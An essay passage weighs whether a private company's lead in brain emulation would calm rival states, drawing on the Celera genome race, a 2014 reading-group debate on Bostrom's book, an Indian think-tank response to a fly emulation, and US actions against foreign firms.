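Some people would expect a private lead to calm rival states, because a company doesn't represent a country. It has no army, it wants customers abroad, and its scientists publish with foreign colleagues. The contest over the human genome gives this view some support, since Celera's challenge sped up the public project without turning the governments involved against each other.

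A debate about Bostrom's book supports it too. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group that Katja Grace led, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its few atomic bombs just after the Second World War. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had survived far worse losses in 1941 and 1942. Grace found it plausible for the United States but noted that a small group would have struggled to do the same. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought an economically dominant company would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources. If Grace and Christiano are right, rivals have little to fear from the company itself but would have to worry about the government most able to confiscate its work.

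The early reaction to Eon was mild. The Observer Research Foundation warned in an essay that digitized minds in military systems could speed up decisions and make escalation more likely, but it did not present the fly emulation as an American achievement or ask for an Indian emulation program. It recommended privacy rules for brain data, security standards, audits and supervised trials, coordinated by India's cybersecurity agency, biotechnology department and defense research organization. One analyst's essay about a fly emulation is weak evidence of how a defense ministry would respond to a mouse emulation, but it does show that, within weeks, a private demonstration can prompt a proposal to involve a military research agency.

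Governments also don't always see foreign companies as neutral. Washington treated the Chinese owners of TikTok and Grindr as a security problem, though both were private companies. Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026 that Washington could interrupt their supply. Customers of an American emulation company would face the same risk, and their governments would probably remember the case.

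A private lead is likely to reassure rival states only while the company's own government visibly leaves it alone. Officials could try to hide a takeover by using a contract with secrecy clauses instead of buying the company. But the company's scientists would stop publishing and speaking at conferences, and foreign colleagues would notice, just as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission.
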